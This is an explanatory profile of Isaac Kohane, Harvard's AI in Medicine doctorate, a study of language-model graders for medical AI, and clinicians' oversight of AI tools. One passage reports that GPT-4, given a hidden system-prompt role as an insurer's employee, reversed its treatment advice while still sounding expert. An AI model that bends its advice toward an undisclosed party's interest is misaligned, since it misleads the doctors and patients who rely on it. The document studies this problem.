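# Isaac Kohane, Harvard's AI in Medicine PhD Track and the Training of Clinicians

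## Who is Isaac Kohane, and why did Kohane's department start a doctorate in medical AI?

Isaac "Zak" Kohane is a pediatric endocrinologist and computer scientist who chairs the Department of Biomedical Informatics (DBMI) at Harvard Medical School. Biomedical informatics is the study of how to collect, analyze and use data in biology and medicine. In 2023 the department announced a PhD track called Artificial Intelligence in Medicine (AIM), and the first students started in 2024. Kohane directs the track with Sebastian Schneeweiss, a Harvard professor of medicine and epidemiology.

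AIM students come from fields such as computer science, engineering and mathematics, and learn to build AI systems for medicine. Harvard teaches doctors to use such systems in separate courses, such as Harvard Medical School's *AI in Clinical Medicine*, where Kohane also lectures.

Much of the current interest in medical AI concerns large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions and reason in ordinary language. ChatGPT made them familiar to the public in November 2022. By then, Kohane had worked on older kinds of medical AI for almost forty years.

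### A thesis on time, then a residency

Kohane grew up in Geneva and studied biology at Brown University, where he took a computer science class in 1977. In the interview *One Med-AI Won't Fit All* (about Digital Health, August 2026), he recalled turning down better-paid computing jobs, mostly in the defense industry, to go to medical school. His first year went badly, as he had expected a science and found something closer to an art. Mentors sent him to Peter Szolovits, a young computer scientist at MIT who worked on clinical AI, and Kohane added a PhD in computer science to his medical degree. He received the PhD from Boston University in 1987.

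The thesis dealt with expert systems, programs that reason from medical knowledge that people have written down for them. Kohane (1987), in *Temporal Reasoning in Medical Expert Systems*, argued that these programs diagnosed poorly because they could not reason about time. For example, a patient's record might contain jaundice, abdominal pain and a blood transfusion. A program that ignores dates must rank hepatitis B from the transfusion high on its list. A doctor would hardly consider it after learning that the jaundice came just after birth, the pain after an appendectomy, and the transfusion during a later cesarean. The order of events is not enough either. If the jaundice came one day after the transfusion, the order fits hepatitis B, but the virus takes much longer than that to incubate. If the jaundice came two months after the transfusion and the pain 45 days after it, hepatitis B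 belongs near the top again. Kohane wrote a software package to represent such intervals and a prototype diagnostic program that used it. The problem he was solving comes from the way doctors take a patient's history, and an engineer who had never seen that done could easily have missed it.

Szolovits then told Kohane to finish clinical training. Kohane says the wording was probably different, but he remembers Szolovits saying that he got little respect from physicians and that an AI researcher who had trained as a physician would have "much more credibility." Kohane trained in pediatrics and remembers it as probably the happiest period of his life. He chose endocrinology because he liked hormonal feedback loops and the faculty thought mathematically. Afterwards he kept seeing patients, but less and less as his research grew.

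The AIM track follows this advice only in part. According to Harvard Medical School, its students take clinical courses and do hospital rotations alongside medical students, so they see some of the work their software is meant to help with. They do not become doctors. Szolovits was talking about whether physicians will listen to a computer scientist, and for Kohane that took full clinical training. A rotation can show an engineer how a ward runs without giving the engineer much authority there. Each AIM student also has a mentor based in a hospital, who may lend the student some authority. Requiring less than Szolovits recommended is practical because few people will complete two long trainings, and a track that required both would produce very few people who build medical AI.

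### The department and its two kinds of student

Kohane and Alexa McCray led Harvard Medical School's Center for Biomedical Informatics, founded in 2005. On July 1, 2015, the school's dean, Jeffrey Flier, turned it into a full department with Kohane as its first chair. In Harvard Medical School's *New Department of Biomedical Informatics*, Flier described the field as two communities growing together, one working with health care data and the other studying disease at the level of molecules and biological systems. The department's PhD program is now split in roughly the same way, between the AI in Medicine (AIM) track and the older Bioinformatics and Integrative Genomics (BIG) track.

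Teaching was part of the department's plan from the start. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Medical School makes biomedical informatics a full-scale department* described a mission to educate both graduate students, who would become research scientists, and medical students, who would need to use computational tools well.

The case for teaching the future doctors rested on how doctors and residents at a Boston hospital answered a question from Arjun Manrai, a former student of Kohane's. He asked them how likely someone who tests positive is to have a disease that affects one person in a thousand, if the test has a false positive rate of 5 percent. The chance is about 2 percent, because among a thousand people, about 50 healthy ones will test positive along with the one who is ill. More than three-quarters got it wrong, and the most common answer was 95 percent.

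Kohane had a different argument for training research students. He said medicine needed "quants," people with exceptional quantitative skill who wanted to change biology and medicine. One of them, he argued, could probably do more good than any single doctor by spotting early signs of disease, finding treatments or catching drugs that do not work. As evidence he cited the Clarity Challenge, a contest in which thirty teams received the medical histories and genome sequences of three families, each with a child whose illness doctors suspected was genetic. Seven teams agreed on useful diagnoses for two of the children, one of whom had waited 11 years for an answer. Two of the hospitals that fielded winning teams had already seen one of the patients without reaching a diagnosis. Kohane concluded that computational experts, geneticists and clinicians working together could find diagnoses that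 the ordinary process had not.

The contest is decent evidence for mixed teams but weaker evidence for training one person in several fields, since specialists from different fields can also form a mixed team. The contestants also had genome sequences and a prepared case, so the mix of skills may not explain all of their success. Chirag Patel, one of the department's first faculty members, gave a more modest reason for such training: it was hard to find anyone who could "bridge those worlds."

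### GPT-4, a book and a journal

In October 2022 Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, emailed Kohane to say that it would be very worthwhile to take his phone call. Lee had secret early access to GPT-4, the large language model that OpenAI released the following March. Kohane said on Microsoft Research's podcast *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited* that he was torn, because he respected Lee and thought him sober, but Lee was describing something Kohane had believed was thirty years away. Kohane then tried the model. Carey Goldberg, a journalist who had relied on him for about 25 years to deflate scientific hype, remembers him calling at seven one morning, "just beside himself."

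Within days of ChatGPT's release, a colleague who ran a clinic wrote to Lee that the receptionist was already using it to write notes to patients after their visits. The message prompted Lee and Kohane to write a book. They knew that such models invent facts, and they decided that health professionals needed an account of what the technology could and could not do. Kohane brought in Goldberg because he expected that he and Lee would otherwise write something too academic to read. Lee, Goldberg and Kohane (2023), in *The AI Revolution in Medicine*, had to guess at much of this because they wrote before hospitals could use GPT-4. Lee credits Kohane with the book's phrase "trust but verify," a rule for doctors checking a machine's work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the foreword, as the moderator noted at a launch event recorded by Countway Library. The book's optimism therefore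 came partly from people whose companies stood to gain from medical use of the model, although Goldberg's account of Kohane as a habitual skeptic somewhat offsets this concern.

The journal *NEJM AI* has a similar audience. The leaders of the *New England Journal of Medicine* first proposed it to Kohane around 2019, but he declined because he thought the research at that time would interest AI researchers more than practicing physicians. They asked again in about early 2023, and he agreed to edit it. In the August 2026 interview, Kohane dates the first issue to January 2023, which is a year too early. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Beam, Drazen and colleagues, 2023), an editorial Kohane co-wrote, announced on March 30, 2023 that the journal would start in 2024. The publisher's press release, *NEJM AI to Educate Clinicians About Artificial Intelligence Applications in Medicine* (NEJM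 Group, 2023), is dated December 12, and a library record for *NEJM AI* (NEJM Group, 2024) dates the first issue to January 2024.

Over the same period, Kohane says, the department hired new faculty and shifted from machine learning and bioinformatics further into AI.

### Where the doctorate came from

Kohane attributed the AIM track to "consumer demand" in Harvard Political Review's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, an interview from soon after the first application round closed. Applicants to the BIG track kept saying that they wanted to work on clinical AI, but they could not do so there because the National Human Genome Research Institute funded that track. Kohane added that large language models had made the opportunity in medicine even clearer. He gave much the same account to Gehrman (2024) in *How Generative AI Is Transforming Medical Education*, but there he said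 that bioinformatics students were asking for a PhD in AI.

Kohane's formal role in the track is easier to document than his share of the idea. Harvard Medical School (2023) announced the track with Kohane and Schneeweiss as co-directors, and still named both in late 2026. Kohane is also one of eight faculty members for the track on a departmental list from Harvard Medical School. With Manrai and Patel, he teaches the school's *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine I*, a seminar on judging research in the field. He has been the track's most visible advocate in the press.

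More than 400 students applied for the first seven places, and Kohane argues that medicine also needs the program's graduates. In *Gift Empowers Trainees To Leverage Clinical AI for Better Health*, Harvard Medical School's November 2024 announcement of a $6 million donation, he said that AI applications in medicine had surged without a matching supply of people who know how to make them safe, effective and workable in the daily routine of patients and clinicians. He told the *Harvard Political Review* that the health system already cannot meet demand from an aging population. If AI is to fill some of that gap, he argued, the engineers who build it must understand hospital workflow, regulation and ethics as well as computation.

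The donors, Keith and Katherine Dunleavy, made a similar argument from experience. Keith founded the health care technology company Inovalon, and Katherine is an internist. They said they had repeatedly seen people with great technical talent and ample resources struggle because they did not understand how health care is delivered or administered, or how new treatments are discovered. Lucia Morris, a first-year AIM student, told Paulus (2024) of *The Harvard Crimson* that students who build tools can try them in clinics and improve them, instead of leaving "super cutting-edge models" unused in an online code repository.

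These accounts all come from people who run, fund or attend the program. They are plausible, and the Dunleavys' account comes from an industry that hires such graduates, but none of these people gives a figure for unfilled jobs or for tools that failed because their makers did not know medicine.

The timing is also awkward, because Kohane told Gehrman that the gap in the workforce would be huge "for a few years" but that the first AIM students would graduate in about five years. The department's two-year master's degree in biomedical informatics, which it announced together with the AIM track, would supply people sooner. The doctorate makes more sense if medicine still needs people who can do original research on these systems after the first rush of hiring, and Kohane does expect openings in academia and research when the students finish.

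### If industry leads, why train builders at a university?

Kohane concedes that companies have produced most of the advances in AI over the last 15 years. The best models also tend to be the largest, which favors firms whose business is building them. But in *‘The bulk of the benefit and the threat is actually humans’* (Boles, 2026), he called it an illusion that universities are irrelevant. He thinks they should work out the right applications of AI and the ethical frameworks that should govern it. Kohane objects to the assumption that the heads of AI companies either have the necessary ethical guidance or can buy it, since ethical frameworks differ from place to place. His research on the values in clinical AI has made him attentive to such differences. He said universities have long traditions of thought about these questions in the humanities, the history of science, government and law.

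In *The New Gravity* (2025), Akbarialiabad, Grada and colleagues independently reach a similar position. They accept that the center of AI innovation has moved to industry and propose four duties for academic medical centers: explaining the biology behind AI predictions, combining clinical, ethical and social perspectives, evaluating clinical tools independently, and protecting patients whom commercial datasets leave out.

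Most of this is an argument for research and does not by itself justify a doctorate for engineers. The ethical half of Kohane's answer relies on philosophers, historians and lawyers, who could do the work without the department admitting any computer scientists. The half about applications comes closer to justifying the degree. To learn whether a tool belongs on a ward, someone has to build or adapt it, try it there, and tell a bad model from a good one that does not fit the way nurses and doctors work. A PhD student can spend years on that, but a professor with a grant and two hired programmers can do it too.

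The better reason to award degrees is where the graduates go. Kohane estimated in 2024 that 60 percent of them would enter industry. He also expects most hospitals to appoint a head of AI, who will need to assess and choose products, and he sees a use for graduates in government and regulation. If companies keep building the leading models, graduates who work on them will help carry what universities learn about good applications into those products. This argument depends on a forecast about students who had only just enrolled. Sending graduates into industry also has a drawback. Kohane has said that the greatest danger is medical AI in the hands of organizations that do not put patients first, for example by tuning a system to save money at the expense of some of them. A graduate who joins such a company will know more about patients than most engineers there, but will still work to the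 company's priorities. The independent evaluation that Akbarialiabad and colleagues want from academic medicine would fall mainly to the 40 percent who do not enter industry.

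## What was announced in 2023, and what do AIM students do?

In 2023, Harvard Medical School announced the AIM track, a program for people who would build medical AI. Applications would open that September for a start in fall 2024. The department wanted applicants with computational or quantitative training and "impactful" research experience in AI or machine learning. It offered them specially prepared datasets drawn from real patient care, clinical courses at the medical school and rotations in Boston hospitals, to teach them to build tools that hospitals and clinics need. The department also hoped to train leaders for industry as well as universities.

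Healthcare Innovation, a trade publication, reported the launch in more detail, giving the program's mission as creating technology and research that "transform medicine around the world" and improve "both the quality and equity of health outcomes." In the 2023 descriptions of the program, students would "build tools" and learn to "create AI." Neither the department nor the trade report mentioned deciding whether a hospital should adopt an AI system, or supervising one that doctors already use. The track does teach some judgment through the AI in Medicine I seminar, and the best-documented student project is a method for grading AI systems.

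The master's degree in the same announcement is a separate program that covers biomedical informatics in general. Nils Gehlenborg, an associate professor in the department, leads it. Students take courses for a year and then spend a year on a thesis with a faculty mentor. The program replaced an existing master's that gave students less time for research.

### Who gets in

In Harvard Medical School's *Applying to AIM & FAQs*, which covers admission for fall 2027, the department says the track is not for people with no computer science skills or background in AI. Applicants need research experience and a command of statistics, linear algebra, computer science and machine learning. Knowledge of biology or medicine helps but is not required, and neither is a master's degree.

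The older BIG track also takes biology majors who are good at programming and quantitative methods, according to Harvard Medical School's *Applying to BIG*. Applicants must choose one track or the other. The two have separate courses, faculty and advising, although Harvard Medical School's *Welcome to BMI!* describes all the students as one cohort that shares events such as an annual retreat.

Kohane's description of the intended AIM student matches the admission rules. He told Harvard Medical School in 2024 that the track was looking for quantitative students "right out of college" with a demonstrated interest in biology and medicine. However, when Harvard Medical School announced a gift from the venture capital firm Breyer Capital, it wrote that the track would produce "physician-scientists and computational biologists." A physician-scientist is normally a doctor who also does research,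 and the track does not train students to become physicians. Jim Breyer, the firm's founder, used the same phrase in his own statement, so the wording may be specific to the gift. The admission rules are a better guide to whom the track trains because they determine who is admitted.

Not all AIM students come "right out of college." Roshan Kenia, who started in 2025, already had a master's in computer science from Columbia and had spent eight months at MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

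In mid-2026, Harvard Medical School's *Current AIM Students* listed seven students who entered in 2024 and four who entered in 2025. Fewer than 2 percent of the first year's applicants could get in. The department does not appear to have published applicant numbers for later years or a reason for the smaller second class.

### From courses to a thesis

Harvard Medical School's *AIM Coursework* lists six required courses. AI in Medicine I and II cover the main methods, including computer vision, which interprets images such as scans, and the language models behind chatbots. They also cover graph neural networks, which learn from data about linked things, such as proteins that interact. AIM Clinical Experience I and II expose students to medical practice. The last two courses cover clinical data and its uses, and the responsible conduct of science.

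For the clinical part, the track works with the Harvard-MIT Program in Health Sciences and Technology, and other PhD students from both universities join the hospital rotations. Harvard's descriptions of the track do not give the number of hours AIM students spend in hospitals, so it is hard to tell how much of a doctor's work they see.

Students also choose electives, which they can take elsewhere at Harvard, including at the schools of public health, engineering and business, or at MIT. The required number is three in *AIM Coursework* and at least four in Harvard Medical School's *AIM Curriculum*. Neither Harvard page is dated, but the menu on the track's website links to *AIM Curriculum*, so "at least four" is probably the current rule.

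*AIM Coursework* and *AIM Curriculum* also list different teachers for AI in Medicine I and II. Both name Kohane, Arjun Manrai and Marinka Zitnik, but only *AIM Coursework* adds Chirag Patel, and only *AIM Curriculum* adds Pranav Rajpurkar and Kun-Hsing Yu. Healthcare Innovation named all six at the launch. Patel does teach AI in Medicine I, so the *AIM Curriculum* list is incomplete even if the rest of that page is newer. The simplest explanation is that the teachers change from year to year and nobody updates every page.

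During the first year, students try out at least two labs. Stays usually last 8 to 12 weeks, and at least one must be in the lab of an AIM faculty member, according to Harvard Medical School's *AIM Rotations and Joining a Lab*. The school's March 2026 report to one of the track's donors says that every student tries three labs, and it describes Kenia's stays. Kenia first joined Rajpurkar's lab and developed AI agents that compete in medical imaging contests without human help. He then moved to Bill Lotter's lab at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, where he represented individual organs as a network to detect abnormalities. He planned a third stay before choosing a thesis mentor.

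Harvard's pages list conflicting deadlines for joining a lab permanently, either the summer of the first year or March 31 of the second. By June of the second year, students must pass a qualifying exam to show they have the scholarship and skills to complete a thesis. At some point, each student must also serve as an unpaid teaching fellow for one four-credit course or two two-credit courses.

Co-mentorship is the most unusual part of the degree. By the end of the second year, each student picks a technical mentor and a clinical mentor based in a hospital. A student who models organs from scans, for instance, would have one adviser who can tell whether the model is sound and another who knows what a radiologist would do with the result. The department expects the hospitals to benefit too. The extent of the clinical mentor's power is less clear. A faculty committee oversees each thesis, and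 *AIM Curriculum* requires the committee to include at least one member of the AIM faculty but does not mention a clinician. If the clinical mentor is not on the committee, the student could treat that mentor's advice as optional.

### Who pays

AIM students receive five years of funding as long as they make satisfactory progress. In the BIG track, the program pays for the first two years and the thesis adviser pays after that. Harvard does not specify in its advice to AIM applicants whether their funding is split the same way. The new track needed separate funding because BIG's federal funding did not cover clinical AI.

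The largest known gift is the Dunleavy Foundation's $6 million, which Harvard announced in the week before Paulus reported it on November 13, 2024. It consists of a $1 million grant and a $5 million endowment. At an annual payout of 5 percent, the endowment would provide about $250,000 a year. Besides the AIM track, the gift supports master's students, undergraduates and postdoctoral researchers through internships, events and a hackathon where selected undergraduates work with clinical data. Harvard has not published the share that goes to AIM students.

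The Breyer gift is harder to date because Harvard's announcement of Breyer Capital's support is undated. It also gives no sum, only a promise to fund training "over the next several years." Harvard Medical School reported a $400,000 grant from the Breyer Family Foundation for fellowships in the track in another undated notice. Both contain nearly the same statement from Jim Breyer, so they probably describe one gift. Kenia was the first Breyer fellow, for the 2025–26 academic year, which suggests that the money was in place by 2025. Harvard also lists two students as Janssen Fellows but doesn't say who pays for those fellowships.

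There is no public evidence that any donor has influenced admissions, courses or research topics. The department published the track's mission, core courses and co-mentorship rule more than a year before Harvard announced the Dunleavy gift. This is somewhat reassuring, but donors and universities often talk for a long time before announcing a gift, and the terms of the gifts do not appear to be public.

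The donors have relevant connections and interests. Harvard Medical School disclosed that Keith Dunleavy sits on its Board of Fellows and Katherine Dunleavy on its Advisory Council on Education. Breyer Capital invests in young companies that apply computing to biomedicine, and Harvard called the firm's gift an "investment." Such companies will want to hire AIM graduates, so an investor in them can benefit from the track without interfering in it. The gifts may matter more for what the department chooses not to do, because a program that depends on health technology money has a reason to avoid research that would embarrass the industry, even if no donor asks it to.

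### What the first fellows work on

The first two Dunleavy Fellows are Thomas Buckley and Andrew Zhou, who both described their work in Harvard University's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health Outcomes*. Zhou looks for better ways to represent molecules in software, so that a model can predict which ones might work as antibiotics and chemists can test fewer. Buckley studies whether AI can diagnose patients. As a first-year undergraduate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, he was diagnosed with melanoma while working on a class project about detecting it by machine. That led to a summer program in Kohane's department and then to the doctorate.

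Buckley's research is the best documented of any AIM student's, but it is weak evidence of what the training adds. The department chose Buckley from hundreds of applicants, and it selects for research experience, so Buckley might have done well in any good computer science program. The other students' output is also hard to judge from the outside. Harvard Medical School's *AIM in the News*, for example, credits its stories to faculty labs rather than to students.

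The project that drew the most attention was Dr. CaBot, an AI system that Buckley built with Manrai to teach diagnosis. According to Caruso in *An AI System With Detailed Diagnostic Reasoning Makes Its Case*, it runs on o3, an OpenAI language model, and Buckley added a search tool that covers millions of research abstracts. The system can also search several thousand old cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which help it imitate the way an expert explains a diagnosis. In October 2025 the journal printed Dr. CaBot's analysis of a 36-year-old man with sepsis beside that of Gurpreet Dhaliwal, a leading diagnostician. Neither had access to the other's reasoning, according to NEJM Clinician, and the editors left any errors in the AI's text. The two reached comparable diagnoses. This was the first AI-generated diagnosis the journal had published, but a single case reveals very little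 about accuracy. Buckley and Manrai said the system was not ready for clinical use.

### PrecepTron, a grader for medical AI

Buckley's later project is about how to measure that accuracy. Researchers who test a medical AI system often ask doctors to grade its written answers. This is slow and expensive, so the panels of doctors tend to be small, and another panel might have given different grades. Many researchers now have a language model do the grading. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) tested how well that works and built their own grader, PrecepTron.

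They began with 9,217 scores from earlier studies, in which 11 physicians had graded answers written by 160 clinicians and nine AI models. Some answers were diagnoses of the journal's difficult teaching cases or of real emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Others were treatment decisions.

The team then gave eight existing language models the scoring guides the physicians had used. No model agreed with the physicians as well as the physicians agreed with each other on all five tasks. The models also disagreed with each other. On one set of diagnostic cases, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an average score of 74 percent, the same as the physicians, while GPT-5 gave 59 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave 57 percent. Claude was the harshest of the three on the journal's cases and the most lenient on the emergency cases. A study's result could therefore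 depend on which model graded the answers.

The team built PrecepTron from Qwen3-32B, an openly available model that a hospital can run on a single powerful graphics processor without sending patient data elsewhere. They kept the model's original parameters fixed and trained a small set of new ones on answers that physicians had scored. They needed only 2 to 46 cases per task. Most of these answers had received high marks, so a model could do well in training by giving high marks to everything. The team prevented this by repeating the examples with low and middling marks. When they skipped this step on one task, the share of matching scores stayed about the same, but agreement corrected for chance fell from 0.72 to 0.51, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

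Training raised agreement with the physicians on the journal's cases from 82 to 92 percent, which is how often the physicians agreed with each other. On the diagnostic cases where the three commercial models had differed so much, agreement rose from 46 to 61 percent. GPT-5 and Claude reached only about 30 percent on those cases, but Gemini reached 68 percent without extra training. The journal's cases are scored from 0 to 5, and the team counted a score as agreeing if it was within one point, so these figures are higher than they would be under a strict standard.

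PrecepTron also reproduced the main findings of five published studies when the team used it to regrade the answers. This shows that it imitates the original graders well but, as Buckley and colleagues acknowledge, not that those graders were right, because PrecepTron learned their preferences along with any biases they had.

The most interesting result came from an experiment too large for human graders. The team showed GPT-5 medical cases a little at a time and graded its answer at each stage. The cases included 50 from the journal that were too recent to have been in GPT-5's training data. A typical case is about 1,080 words long. After roughly the first 40 words or fewer, GPT-5 included the right diagnosis in a list of ten possibilities in 42 percent of the cases, but ranked it first in only 12 percent.

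Many published studies give models credit for a list of ten possible diagnoses. A model can apparently earn much of that credit by matching a patient's age and first symptoms to a familiar pattern. Doctors also have to change their minds when a new test result contradicts their first guess, and a single score at the end of a case does not show whether a model can do that. Buckley and colleagues suggest that future evaluations release the information in stages and give models credit for updating their answers sensibly.

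The 2023 announcement left out this kind of evaluation, which required clinicians as well as engineers. Many of the paper's 18 authors work in hospitals. The two senior authors are Manrai and Adam Rodman, who works in the department of medicine at Beth Israel Deaconess. The project therefore had much the same mix of expertise as co-mentorship, whether or not the two are Buckley's official mentors.

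PrecepTron can only grade answers that already exist. Some of the five studies were randomized trials in which doctors worked with or without GPT-4. The team could regrade those doctors' answers but could not rerun the trials. Researchers still need doctors to take part in studies of how AI advice changes their decisions.

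## What does Kohane say clinicians need in order to judge and supervise AI?

Doctors who use medical AI need different knowledge from the people who build it. Kohane's views on what doctors need are spread across a 2021 letter, several papers on the values in AI advice, and a series of talks and interviews. He has explained in some detail what clinicians should watch for, but says much less about how a medical school should teach it.

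### Noticing when a system stops working

In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and six colleagues, including Kohane, asked whether clinicians were ready to recognize when an AI system fails. The letter was about dataset shift, in which a system performs poorly because the data it was developed on do not match the patients it is used on.

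The University of Michigan's hospital, for example, used an Epic Systems model that warned staff of possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In April 2020 the Covid-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients, and the model began raising false alarms. Many patients now had a fever from the virus, so fever no longer pointed to bacterial sepsis as it had before. The hospital's AI committee, which one of the letter's authors chaired, switched the model off.

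Other shifts are harder to spot. One model for predicting hip fractures depended on which scanner and technician had produced the image, and surgeons' ink marks on the skin can cause errors in software that classifies skin conditions. An urban hospital may buy rural practices whose patients differ from its own. After a celebrity's diagnosis, people with few or no symptoms may come in for tests.

Finlayson and colleagues want clinicians to notice when a prediction conflicts with their own judgment, and to ask whether their patients or ways of working have recently changed. Clinicians should report problems to a hospital committee, which can have the model retrained or turn it off. The committee should make reporting easy and tell clinicians what it did about their concerns.

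Kohane also makes his most direct call for training in the letter. He and his co-authors recommend that these committees support "ongoing clinical education" for anyone who uses an AI model, including on how not to use it. They were worried about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. For example, radiologists who relied too heavily on software for reading mammograms had become worse at detecting disease. But the recommendation is one entry in a long checklist, and they do not describe what the education should contain.

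Their approach works only if doctors form their own opinions, and best when the failure is obvious. Staff will complain about constant false alarms, but if a model misses slightly more cases in one group of patients, each doctor may see too few of them to notice. On Microsoft Research's podcast in May 2025, Kohane gave an even harder example, in which an AI system set a drug's dose 20 percent too high and complications rose from 1 percent to 5 percent as a result. His remedy was a record he calls MedLog, which would store the data, the context and the exact version of the AI behind each decision. Hospitals could then search for patterns that no individual doctor would see.

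The 2021 letter also assumes that a hospital knows which systems its doctors use. In Few and Far Between's *Episode 69* (2026), Kohane said that more than half of American doctors now use advanced AI models every day to make decisions. The favorite is OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions. Doctors log in individually and their hospitals do not oversee it, so a doctor who spots a bad answer may have no committee to report it to. As far as Kohane can tell, advertising pays for the tool. He disclosed that the publisher of *NEJM AI*, the journal he edits, has a deal with OpenEvidence, and said he had no part in it.

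### Seeing whose values are in the advice

Kohane worries more about the values of AI models than about invented facts. He said in May 2025 that models were inventing facts less often, and that doctors mostly use them to jog their memory and then judge the answer independently. A model's goals are harder to check than the facts it gives.

Kohane's usual example comes from *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote. A 13-year-old boy is at the tenth percentile for height. His growth hormone level is low but not absent, and his other tests are normal. When the researchers told GPT-4 that it was a pediatric endocrinologist, it recommended growth hormone. In a separate session, they gave it the same case but told it that it worked for the boy's insurance company, and it recommended against treatment.

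Kohane, a pediatric endocrinologist, thinks the insurer's answer was the better medicine, because a child who is not truly deficient may gain only an inch or two from years of daily injections. The case is therefore poor evidence that AI gives bad advice when it works for an insurer. But both answers sounded expert, and a doctor who saw only one would not have known that giving the model a different role would reverse it. The decision is worth tens of thousands of dollars a year for a single patient. Kohane expects insurers, hospitals and drug companies to put such roles into system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model, which users normally do not see.

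Doctors can't detect a hidden instruction in an AI tool through medical knowledge alone. They can learn to ask who set up the tool and who profits from it, but they depend on the vendor for answers. According to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*, Kohane has since led a paper proposing labels that would show the priorities built into clinical AI tools.

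A label requires a way to measure values, which is the purpose of the Human Values Project, an international effort led by Kohane's department. *The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) makes the case for it using triage, the decision about which patients to treat first. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) described an experiment in which Kohane chose which patient to treat first in each of 200 simulated pairs, then gave the same pairs to GPT-4, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. All three agreed with him less when both patients were acutely ill. When he showed them sample clinical decisions, GPT-4 agreed with him more, but Claude agreed with him less and became less consistent. One doctor's choices are a weak basis for ranking models, but the experiment suggests that a hospital cannot count on examples to make a model decide as its doctors would.

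The project has also asked doctors around the world whether they would put a feeding tube in a woman with severe anorexia against her will. She is vomiting, her electrolytes look bad and the doctor hears no bowel sounds, but her heart rate and ECG are normal. She refuses to eat but promises to eat tomorrow. Kohane told Boles in October 2026 that the doctors split 50-50, and so did the AI models. Across the project's cases, he said, American doctors gave patients' autonomy much more weight than doctors in East Asia, South America or Central Europe did, and the models gave it less weight than the Americans did.

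If a hospital has bought only one model, an even split among models does not help its patients. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026), which Kohane co-wrote, examines how much a single model's answers vary. The team had a language model draft cases in which two reasonable treatments favor different values, such as respecting the patient's wishes or preventing harm. Physicians rejected more than half of the drafts they reviewed and edited about half of the 50 that remained. Twenty-five U.S.-based physicians each decided every case, and 12 models each answered every case ten times. In 24 cases, no more than 70 percent of the physicians chose the same option. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82 percent of the cases, and the models' answers did not vary more in the cases that divided the physicians.

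The models' explanations usually mentioned values on both sides before settling on one option. A doctor who reads one balanced explanation could easily miss that the model would choose the same side almost every time.

Eight of the models had priorities within the range of the individual physicians. The other four, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4, gave autonomy only 6 to 13 percent of the weight, compared with 44 percent for the physicians as a group. These figures depend partly on how the team labeled the values at stake in each case. When other physicians redid the labels, only six of the 12 models kept the same top value, although the ranking of models by their distance from the physicians changed less. A label on a model showing how far it departs from a group of physicians would therefore be more reliable than one listing autonomy as its top value. It would also need regular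 updates, because the results apply only to the versions tested.

### Learning by use

In August 2025, Peter Lee asked Kohane on Microsoft Research's podcast whether students were bringing AI into medical education ahead of the faculty. Kohane agreed, and said universities had not embraced many of the tools because they did not know the right way to teach them. He said the only lasting rule so far was to "use them and use them often." He thought a first-year student who could use AI well would learn better and faster than classmates who relied on the curriculum.

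He was blunter in March 2026, when he told medical students on Few and Far Between to use the tools because their schools would not be teaching them how "anytime soon." He advised them to find other students who use AI and keep a shared set of the prompts that work best. He reasoned that even leading AI experts do not fully understand when the tools will work well, so people in each field have to find out for themselves. He said even his own journal could not publish fast enough to keep up.

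This is a good argument for practice, but people learn from practice only if they find out whether the answer was right. A student who gets a fluent but wrong answer about a rare disease may never discover the mistake. Kohane said in the same interview that AI is still "best used by people who know what they're doing," which excludes most first-year students. Ordinary use is also unlikely to reveal a model's values, because Chandak and colleagues needed hundreds of answers from each model to estimate them.

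Carey Goldberg, Kohane and Lee's co-author, asked whether medical students should go without AI for a while so that they learn to think. She suspected that they would start using it fairly early. Kohane did not take up the question, although it matters a great deal for his position because the 2021 letter relies on clinicians' judgment to catch a failing system, and students have to develop that judgment.

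Kohane teaches medical students in a course on what he calls "computational-enabled medicine." He says it attracts many "nerd medical students," so it may not reach those who would otherwise learn the least about AI. He warns his students that they may feel they must wait 10 or 15 years to have enough standing to change medicine, when they could start a company and change it right away. Residents, who are doctors still in training, increasingly call him to ask how to get out.

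Harvard Medical School began teaching AI to a larger group in fall 2024. Gehrman reported that all incoming students in its Health Sciences and Technology track, which it runs with MIT, would take a one-month introduction to AI in health care, including its limits in clinical decisions. Unlike AIM students, these students are training to be doctors, but they are a minority of Harvard's medical students, so Kohane's complaint about medical schools may still apply to Harvard.

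Outside the 2021 letter, Kohane mostly implies that doctors need training. He told the Harvard Political Review that hospitals need people who can assess and acquire AI, but he was describing jobs for technical experts. Yu and colleagues concluded, in a passage that JournalFeed's *Medical AI* quotes, that AI has made a thoughtful physician's guidance "more essential than ever." At Mount Sinai in December 2025, Kohane said the clinicians and researchers who use AI are responsible for building human values into it. Doctors would have to learn a lot about AI to do any of this, but he did not say who should teach them.

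### Too little time to supervise

Kohane doubts that a better curriculum would be enough. On the August 2025 podcast, Lee played a clip of Daniel Chen, a medical student who sits down with patients who have done their own research and explains, for instance, why they probably do not have meningitis. When Lee asked whether medical schools should teach this, Kohane replied, "It's missing the bigger point." He said Chen will still have to see a set number of patients an hour in 2030. Medical schools teach shared decision-making, he said, but in practice doctors use a lot of skill to deflect questions and get through the appointment.

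AI has made these conversations longer. Patients now bring detailed lists of possible diagnoses in confident medical language. An experienced doctor may see that a point is technically true but does not apply to the patient. Explaining why takes time, and Kohane said in March 2026 that nobody has that time in a ten-minute visit. He would have AI do some of the explaining. It could tell patients why their doctor chose a treatment and suggest a question or two to ask.

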